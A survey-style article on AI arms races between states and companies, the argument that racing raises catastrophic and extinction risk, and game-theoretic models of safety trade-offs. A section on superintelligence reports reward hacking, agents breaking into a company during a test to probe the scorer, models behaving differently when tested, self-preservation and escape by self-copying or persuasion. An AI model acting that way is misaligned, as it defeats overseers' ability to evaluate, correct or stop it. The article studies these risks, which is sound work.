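# Arms races in advanced AI and the risk of catastrophe or extinction

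## What an AI arms race is and how it is said to end in catastrophe

An artificial intelligence (AI) race is a competition between companies or states to be the first to build more capable AI. It becomes an arms race when each side builds up mainly because the other does. Most of the literature is about the United States and China, and the few companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many researchers argue that such a race makes catastrophe more likely, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of societies. Some think it could end in human extinction. Critics deny that there is a race, expect rivals to limit it, or find the extinction scenario far-fetched.

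Scholars of war often use "arms race" more narrowly. In 1979, Michael Wallace reserved the term for states whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, rather than for domestic reasons. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, applied this test to military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and found no arms race. One independent estimate put AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 US defence budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. Scharre gave a share of about 1 percent in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Even doubling AI spending in a year would barely change the total budget.

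Scharre instead sees a security dilemma, which Robert Jervis described in 1978. Steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it can strengthen deterrence, but the rival's response can leave both sides worse off than before. For example, Germany took up poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much.

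The fear of extinction concerns very advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Many researchers expect it within a decade, and a few think it already exists. Superintelligence would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition includes scientific creativity and social skills. Loss of control means that advanced AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and no one can correct or stop it.

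### Three contests under one name

AI companies compete for customers, and *AI and Arms Races*, an essay from the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success in this contest. It also points out that the leading companies are not building weapons. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race has no finish line and that leads do not last. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked on the same principle. Arbel and Tokson grant that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to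 the models and the hiring of researchers.

Armed forces compete to adopt AI. Scharre sees this as a contest over which military can change its habits enough to use the technology. The pressure to adopt AI comes from speed. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that made them faster, even if they made them badly.

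The fear of extinction mainly concerns the race to build AGI or superintelligence first. The winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite this as an example of the American belief that the race has already begun, but they doubt that China is taking part.

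These contests overlap because the same companies and chips serve all of them, but evidence about one does not carry over to the others. For example, Scharre's budget figures are evidence against an arms race in military spending, but they do not include the private investment that pays for most AI development.

### How the idea took shape

People worried about losing control of intelligent machines before they worried about a race to build them. In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and said people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure they have given it the right purpose.

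Bostrom connected the two worries in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). With Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, he also published a mathematical model, "Racing to the precipice" (2016), in which teams skimp on safety to finish first. AI and robotics researchers had already signed an open letter against a "global AI arms race" in 2015, but the letter was about autonomous weapons. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger listed "unsafe development races" among the social conditions that make an AI-caused extinction more likely.

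The idea reached a wide public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Many leading researchers then signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety which set "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement does not mention racing, but three researchers at the same center, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), made the connection in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They treated the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with malicious use, accidents in organisations and rogue AI. They thought a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of a disaster from which humanity could not recover.

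### The argument in four premises

Stripped down, the argument runs as follows.

1. Competitors place a very high value on being first.
2. Speed costs safety.
3. The damage from a failure falls on everyone, whoever causes it (a shared hazard).
4. AI of the kind the competitors are trying to build could do catastrophic damage.

Each competitor therefore has reason to go faster than it would without rivals, and gives up some safety to do so. This increases the danger to the world, even though nobody wants that.

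Premise 1 is about what governments believe. A government that expects to dominate the world by being first will hurry, even if its lead would disappear within months. Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of a race can create one, because each country's investment looks like hostile intent to the other.

Much of the support for premise 2 comes from older industries. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ford, which gave itself 25 months to bring out the Pinto against foreign competition and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. They also cite Boeing, whose haste to match Airbus contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites the V-22 Osprey aircraft programme, which, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash and killed 19 service members. The programme's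 manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case illustrates the danger of haste but doesn't show that rivalry causes it. All three cases are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how often competitors trade safety for speed.

Premise 3 helps explain why a competitor might accept a gamble that is terrible for the world. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who believe that building a dangerous system carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, while refraining means a 99 percent chance of losing a war. A simple calculation can assume that building removes the risk of defeat, and value victory at 1, defeat at 0 and extinction at −E. Building is then worth 0.9 − 0.1E and refraining 0.01, so the leaders build unless E is greater than 8.9. At that threshold, they consider extinction almost nine times as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. Leaders who regard defeat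 as the end of their nation may put E close to zero. If both sides build and their risks are independent, the chance of extinction rises from the 10 percent that each accepted to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent.

The danger remains even if one side is cautious. Rendall and colleagues invoke the "unilateralist's curse," in which the least cautious of several actors decides the outcome for all because any one of them can go ahead alone.

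### Why superintelligence might threaten human survival

The extinction claim depends on premise 4 and on a chain of reasoning about machines that have the wrong goals. Here, a machine pursues a goal if it picks actions that bring about some result. The reasoning doesn't require machines to be conscious or to hate people.

The chain begins with training. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they reward a measurable stand-in, and the system learns whatever earns the reward. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The program scored more by hitting the same three targets over and over, crashing and catching fire as it went, than it could have by following the course. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues see this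 as evidence of a more worrying problem, systems that knowingly break rules for a reward. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

Good behaviour during training does not show that a system has the goals its trainers intended, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour while the trainers are watching. The differences may show only later, in situations that training did not cover. Leading systems can also often recognise when they are being tested, and they sometimes change their behaviour in response.

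Almost any goal is easier for an AI system to reach with more resources and harder to reach if it is shut down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only task is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it no longer exists. A system that plans well would therefore tend to protect itself and to gather money, computing power and influence, whatever its final goal.

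A superintelligence that did this would be very hard to stop. It could spread copies of itself through the internet, break into critical systems, or persuade people to leave it running. Critch and Krueger think much narrower abilities could suffice, just as a virus can kill an organism far more intelligent than itself. They call AI "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change. Outstanding skill at research or at manipulating nations might be enough, and so might very fast self-replication.

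The last step in the argument is from loss of control to extinction, which Critch and Krueger base on human fragility. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. They argue that most of the ways a powerful system might reshape the planet would eventually breach one of the conditions for human life, though any particular breach is unlikely, and that humans would die as a side effect. Stephen Hawking compared humans to ants whose anthill is on land that engineers want to flood for a hydroelectric scheme.

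The evidence for these steps is uneven. Researchers have watched real systems exploit flaws in their reward functions and deceive people. The rest is inference about machines nobody has built. The fragility argument in particular depends on treating the system's effects as more or less arbitrary, although developers try hard to make AI useful to people. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds of survival depend on how much effort goes into safety.

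Others doubt that such machines are coming. Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought it far from certain that incremental advances in statistical methods could ever reproduce the breadth of human intelligence. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, in which she found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Incidents since then have added more evidence for the early steps in the chain than for the later ones.

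### Two routes from race to catastrophe

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in racing to superintelligence: humanity may lose control of the AI, the race may start a war, and a rival may overtake one's own country. The first two are the routes to catastrophe. Being overtaken is mainly a national loss, although anyone who expects the winner to impose lasting totalitarian rule would also count that as a catastrophe. Fear of being overtaken also pushes states towards the other two dangers.

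A race leads towards loss of control because it takes time, money and researchers away from alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the aims people intend. It also makes rivals secretive, so they cannot easily share what they learn about safety or debate the risks openly.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a slower path on which no machine escapes. They argue that natural selection works wherever things vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. AI systems fit this description because developers build many kinds and base the next generation on the most successful. Competition favours systems that operate with fewer constraints. For example, a system that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it. Companies that hand work to AI also outcompete those that hold back. People could end up relying on systems they no longer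 understand, and relying on them too heavily to switch them off. The biological analogy is loose, because developers and regulators can decide what to select for, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply that competition leaves them little room to choose.

An AI arms race could lead to war even without superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "flash war", in which several states have automated their defences to keep up with one another, and a false alarm sets off attacks and counterattacks before any human can step in. They cite the stock-market crash of 2010 as a precedent, when trading programs reacted to each other and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes, before the market quickly recovered.

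Leaders might also choose war. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides may enter a crisis believing that they would win. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may also consider a preventive attack, striking before the rival becomes stronger. Rendall and colleagues see reasons why a state might hold back. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a visible leap in a rival's AI might lead a government to do so again.

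### What the main replies attack

| Reply | Premise under attack |
|---|---|
| There is no real race, because AI has no finish line and leads soon leak away. | 1: the value of being first |
| A lead buys safety, because a country far enough ahead can afford to slow down and be careful. | 2: speed costs safety |
| Deterrence restrains, because rivals can threaten retaliation or sabotage against anyone who reaches for dominance. | 1: the value of being first |
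| Shared danger produces restraint, because no competitor wants to die in an accident of its own or a rival's making. | 3: accepted as fact, but taken as a reason to hold back |
| Extinction is implausible, because superintelligence is speculative or would remain under control. | 4: catastrophic damage |

These replies do not form a single position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely and spend part of its lead on safety. His plan requires a lasting lead, which Arbel and Tokson say is unattainable. They reject the race but still regard building superintelligence before solving alignment as "collective suicide with extra steps". Deterrence, whether through nuclear weapons or through the proposed threat of sabotage known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), could keep the winner from gaining dominance, but it would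 not make a rival's software safe.

Doubts about extinction also differ. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, directly challenges premise 4 by calling one well-known scenario of a US–China race "speculative science fiction". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that a theoretical danger draws attention and regulation away from people whom AI already harms, which could be true even if premise 4 were correct. Neither objection rules out the war route, since a war between nuclear powers could kill very many people even if superintelligence never arrives.

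## Mathematical models of how rivals choose their level of safety

Game theorists have tried to make the argument about racing precise by modeling the race as a game in which each competitor decides how careful to be, knowing that its rivals face the same decision. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Most of these models assume that a race is happening and calculate how much safety the players will give up to win it.

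### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so raising safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

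Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by D and chooses safety S. The second team can respond in two ways:

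- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability S, so the second team expects S(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader by dropping its own safety just below S − D. It then wins, and expects about S − D.

Undercutting is worthwhile if S − D is greater than S(1 − e), which simplifies to S > D/e. The leader therefore chooses S = D/e, or total safety if D/e is more than 1. More safety would lead the second team to overtake, and less would add risk without any benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that, at that point, the second team's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

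With a lead D of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50 percent. The second team loses in both cases, but it stays just behind the leader by setting its safety at D/e − D (0 in the first case and 0.3 in the second), and this threat is enough to make the leader accept these risks. In a dead heat, where D = 0, the winner takes no precautions. Once the lead is as large as e, the leader can choose total safety.

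### Enmity, skill, numbers and knowledge

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues assign each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Teams gain little by cutting corners on safety when μ is high, because their capabilities differ a lot, but recklessness can easily decide the race when μ is low.

"Racing to the Precipice" compares three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper suggests this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which methods would work. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows the capability of all the teams.

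The first situation shows most simply why the number of teams matters. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth se. It also adds ε to its risk of disaster, but this matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), again capped at 1. Safety falls as teams are added because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

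The formulas give these chances of disaster for four example races:

| Teams | μ | e | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity and a higher μ always make the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak team will win.

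Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know no one's capability, not even their own. In the first three races, the danger never falls as teams learn more. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner skimps on safety whenever the second team is close behind. Both situations become less likely as μ rises, but the chance that every team is weak falls faster. In the last race, where μ and enmity are both low, the danger is lower when teams also know their rivals' capabilities than when they know only their own.

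### How much luck there is in the race

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a state that leads by L in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mL)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit, the leader's probability of winning approaches 1. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95 percent.

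Public knowledge of capabilities has two opposite effects here. It leads states to compete less when they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply to win when they learn they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, gives an example with high enmity (0.9) in which public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, was above about 6.

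Whether AI is such a race depends on how progress happens. Emery and colleagues suggest that an AI race would be decisive if progress came mainly from adding computing power to known methods, because the current leader would probably stay ahead. If researchers still had to find the right method among many possibilities, a laggard could find it first by luck. The model therefore gives no general reason to withhold information from rivals.

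Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. They find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, because each side has an incentive to rely on the other's care, as countries rely on each other to cut carbon emissions, and because losers tend to be weaker competitors who have taken fewer precautions. This matters for AI because several developers may have powerful systems at the same time.

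### When safer technology leads to more danger

Competitors also choose when to use a technology, and waiting can give them time to understand it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states whose knowledge grows randomly from one period to the next. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better, if it has one. The more powerful version gives the state better odds of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that fully masters the technology can use it without risking a disaster.

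In one example, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster per use, both states always use it. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the lagging state may prefer to wait. Above 20 percent, the leader may wait too, and the states use only the weaker version if the lagging state catches up. If engineers reduce the risk from 21 to 16 percent, each use is safer, but states that would have waited go ahead, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

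The effect ends once a technology is safe enough that states would use the powerful version without further safety improvements. Beyond that point, improvements only reduce the risk. Bitter rivals reach it sooner because they are willing to use a dangerous version. The thresholds of 17 and 20 percent come from an example with made-up numbers, which uses the equilibrium with the least risk when the game has several. The practical lesson is that safety research works best alongside something that stops rivals from responding to safer technology by moving faster.

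In the draft's model, a close race is also not always the most dangerous kind. At moderate enmity, or when the laggard is too weak to have much chance, a gap is safer than a close race because the laggard waits. A capable laggard that badly wants to win instead gambles on an unsafe version, and the leader may take more risks in response. If that laggard catches up, the danger falls because it no longer has to cut corners to have a chance.

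### Developers who copy whatever pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory. Developers in a large population meet in races and tend to copy strategies that earn more, rather than carefully calculating what to do. A SAFE developer takes precautions that reduce its earnings. An UNSAFE developer skips them and works g times as fast, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Inspectors may also catch it, in which case it earns nothing for that round. A third type of developer starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move.

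Each round brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. When the prize is close, it far outweighs the small benefits, and two simple comparisons give the model's main results.

The first compares a world where everyone is unsafe with one where everyone is safe. Unsafe developers earn the prize g times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. They do better as a group if g(1 − p) > 1, or equivalently p < 1 − 1/g.

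The second concerns one developer who is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, with both amounts multiplied by g(1 − p). Safety has the higher expected value only if 1/2 > (3/2)g(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/(3g).

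For developers who can go 1.5 times as fast by ignoring safety, the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the dangerous region between them the dilemma zone. In this zone, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but imitation spreads unsafe behaviour, so regulation helps. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough for safe behaviour to spread on its own, so regulation changes nothing. Below 0.33, the gain from speed outweighs the setbacks, so enforcing precautions makes the population worse off.

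If the prize is far away, however, the benefits from each round matter more, and safe developers can come to dominate without help. In some of these long races, Han and colleagues would even encourage developers to take more risks.

That advice depends on which harms the model includes. In the main version, a setback costs only the developer who caused it. Han and colleagues report similar results when the developers share the loss, but they still measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. A one-in-three chance of losing everything might be a reasonable bet for a start-up. If the same accident could kill people outside the race, haste would benefit society under far fewer conditions. The case against regulation is therefore stronger for ordinary commercial AI than for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

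### Why more firms may mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. This matters for policy because competition between firms usually benefits customers.

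When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good on average. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, Dziuda explained in an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. This could be one reason company leaders warn about AI while spending billions to build it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

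The effect of restricting computing power depends on the same threshold. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm has enough for safety work as well. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see some merit in consolidation, and in a cautious public project that would encourage private firms to slow down. The model is about the danger of building AGI, not about whether a few firms, or one, should hold so much power.

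The effect of adding more labs depends partly on how their hazards combine. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that extra labs make each lab race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given level of effort stays the same. If every new lab adds a fixed hazard, each may put less into research, though total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

### How realistic the assumptions are

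All these models assume a conflict between safety and performance, so they can show what follows from that conflict but cannot be evidence that it exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a plausible mechanism for it: a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

But how much a company loses by being cautious depends partly on the law and on what customers can see. Drug companies are under pressure to be first, yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators demand extensive tests before a drug goes on sale, courts can hold its maker liable, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a good record. AI mostly lacks these protections, and customers find it hard to judge how safe a system is. The comparison suggests that governments could weaken the trade-off between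 speed and safety by requiring every developer to run the same tests.

Slower development isn't always safer. Gan separates the danger of training a more capable system from the danger of continuing to use an existing one. Delay helps if researchers use the time to learn how to make later systems safe. If they learn nothing and the danger comes only from systems already in use, delay prolongs exposure to that danger.

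The winner-take-all assumption is easier to relax. If rivals soon catch up with the leader, as Arbel and Tokson argue, second place is worth more and labs have less incentive to cut corners. Gan considers the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab can get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its own research adds, so the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish. Sharing only news about who is ahead, by contrast, can make a close race fiercer because the lead is still worth having.

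Firms can rush even when they share the prize. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that must decide whether to release a new AI system now or test it first. An early release wins a larger share of the market, but the later firm can still make money. The firms rush when the early advantage is large, and they are more likely to rush when their systems are similar, because a firm whose own system is safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too.

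These firms also differ from the players in the simpler models because they don't know whether their systems are safe. They can learn from tests, which may mislead them, or from what happens after a release. If tests are poor and the systems are alike, each firm may wait for the other to release first and reveal any danger. Competition then leads to fewer early releases than would maximize the firms' joint profits. When the systems are very likely to be unsafe, neither firm releases early, with or without competition.

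So uncertainty about the risk can slow rivals down as well as speed them up. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent any further harm. This is reasonable for a faulty product, but after a loss of control, nobody might be able to withdraw the system.

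## Mathematical models of when rivals race and when they hold back

Most of the models described so far assume a race and calculate how much it reduces safety. Other researchers ask whether rivals who face a common danger would race at all. Their answers differ, largely because they make different assumptions about whether one side's caution makes anyone safer.

A small invented example shows the logic. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to hold back. A state values winning alone at 100, parity with its rival at 60 and losing at 20. If anyone races, a catastrophe follows with probability p, and both states value that at 0. If both race and nothing goes wrong, they end up at parity. One state can then expect these payoffs, which are purely illustrative:

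| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 60 | 20(1 − p) |
| State races | 100(1 − p) | 60(1 − p) |

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice when 100(1 − p) is more than 60, which means p is below 0.4. If the rival races, racing is the better choice at any p below 1, because 60(1 − p) is more than 20(1 − p).

When p is below 0.4, the states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. At p = 0.3, for example, they get 42 each if both race and 60 each if neither does. Above 0.4 the game becomes a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is then a Nash equilibrium, because a state that broke it would get, at p = 0.5, 50 instead of 60. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium too, since a state that held back alone would get 10 instead of 30.

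In a trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 2(1 − p)/(3p), which is 67 percent at p = 0.5 and 29 percent at p = 0.7. An agreement therefore mainly needs a way for each state to verify that the other is keeping to the limit. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties for cheating, because no amount of confidence in the rival is enough to make holding back the better choice.

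The switch comes as late as 0.4 because the example treats catastrophe as only 20 points worse than losing. If both states valued it at −300, the switch would come at 0.1. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the general rule for nearly the same game. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause can be stable once the risk passes 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, once the risk passes 1 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also calls the race a trust dilemma.

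The value of losing does not affect where the switch comes, either in the essay or in the table. This is surprising, because people who defend racing talk mostly about how terrible it would be to lose. A lower value does mean that a state must be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If losing were worth 0 rather than 20, a state at p = 0.5 would need to be 75 percent sure instead of 67 percent.

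The table also assumes that the danger is the same whether one state races or both do. If each racer instead adds its own independent risk, two racers avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − p)², and a mutual race is worth only 60(1 − p)². Once p is above two-thirds, each state does better by holding back even if its rival races, and mutual restraint becomes the only equilibrium. So a mutual race can stop being stable only if a state reduces the danger by holding back while its rival races.

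### Two models of the choice between states

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study a similar game for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline programme and an accelerated one, which gives less priority to reducing risk and so produces a riskier AGI. One country develops AGI first and receives a payoff A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology afterwards.

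The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of acceleration. When the risks weigh more, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The table shows much the same switch, so the prisoner's dilemma in the title describes only part of the model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, likewise suggests that adding cumulative existential risks to such games could create conditions for cooperation.

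Restraint in the RAND game is less demanding than a moratorium, because even the cautious strategy leads to AGI. Governments might accept such restraint more readily than a ban, but they would still face whatever risk the baseline programme carries.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks the same way. Differing views of the risks can lead both to race. Suppose, in the illustrative table, that one government puts p at 0.6 and the other at 0.1. The less worried government races whatever its rival does, and the more worried one, if it knows this, races as well. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the dangers.

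*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause completely to maximise safety. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. In the model, a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, so W measures the winner's advantage and C the harm from losing control.

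Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but by how much depends on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. When σ is 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable state that has paused wins 82 percent of the time. When σ is 0.2, it wins 68 percent of the time, so cutting corners buys less. For two equally capable states, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these results:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Only racing is stable | Racing and pausing are both stable | Only pausing is stable |
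|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

In the top row, a mutual pause can hold once C reaches 1.6, meaning that loss of control is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Many people who take extinction seriously would set C far higher, but at values up to 8.9 each state races if it expects the other to, so a pause may still be hard to agree on.

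The model produces a different problem when one state is clearly ahead. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a capability lead of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Pausing is worthwhile for the leader because it still wins about 62 percent of the time, and the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion" because the laggard exploits the leader's caution. When C is above 3.6, the laggard also prefers to pause.

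Roussel and colleagues assume the 15 percent, basing it loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried only a 5 percent risk, C would have to reach 2.9 instead of 1.6 before equally matched states could sustain a pause. They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because opinion polls, open letters and government summits show growing concern about AI. But evidence that people are worried doesn't show how a head of government would weigh loss of control against supremacy over a rival, which is what C measures.

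### Firms that can wait for safety to catch up

The states in the moratorium model choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Each firm's development speed ranges from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

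A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard) is either constant or grows with how far the firm is above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firm pauses above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up.

Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, with α larger than β. To pace, the firms hold their capabilities at the threshold and advance only as fast as safety does. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases, which depend on the "effective hazard", a single figure that summarises how dangerous it is to start racing from the threshold:

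- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain pacing from a tie at the threshold.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The cutoffs mark where the hazard avoided by pacing outweighs the growth lost. A firm that paces gives up a fraction 1 − g of its speed. If both firms pace, each loses growth from its own slower progress but gains from its rival's, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing together is worthwhile when the hazard it avoids is larger than that loss. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing has no such gain and loses (1 − g)α. Above the upper cutoff, the hazard is great enough that even slowing down alone is worthwhile for a time.

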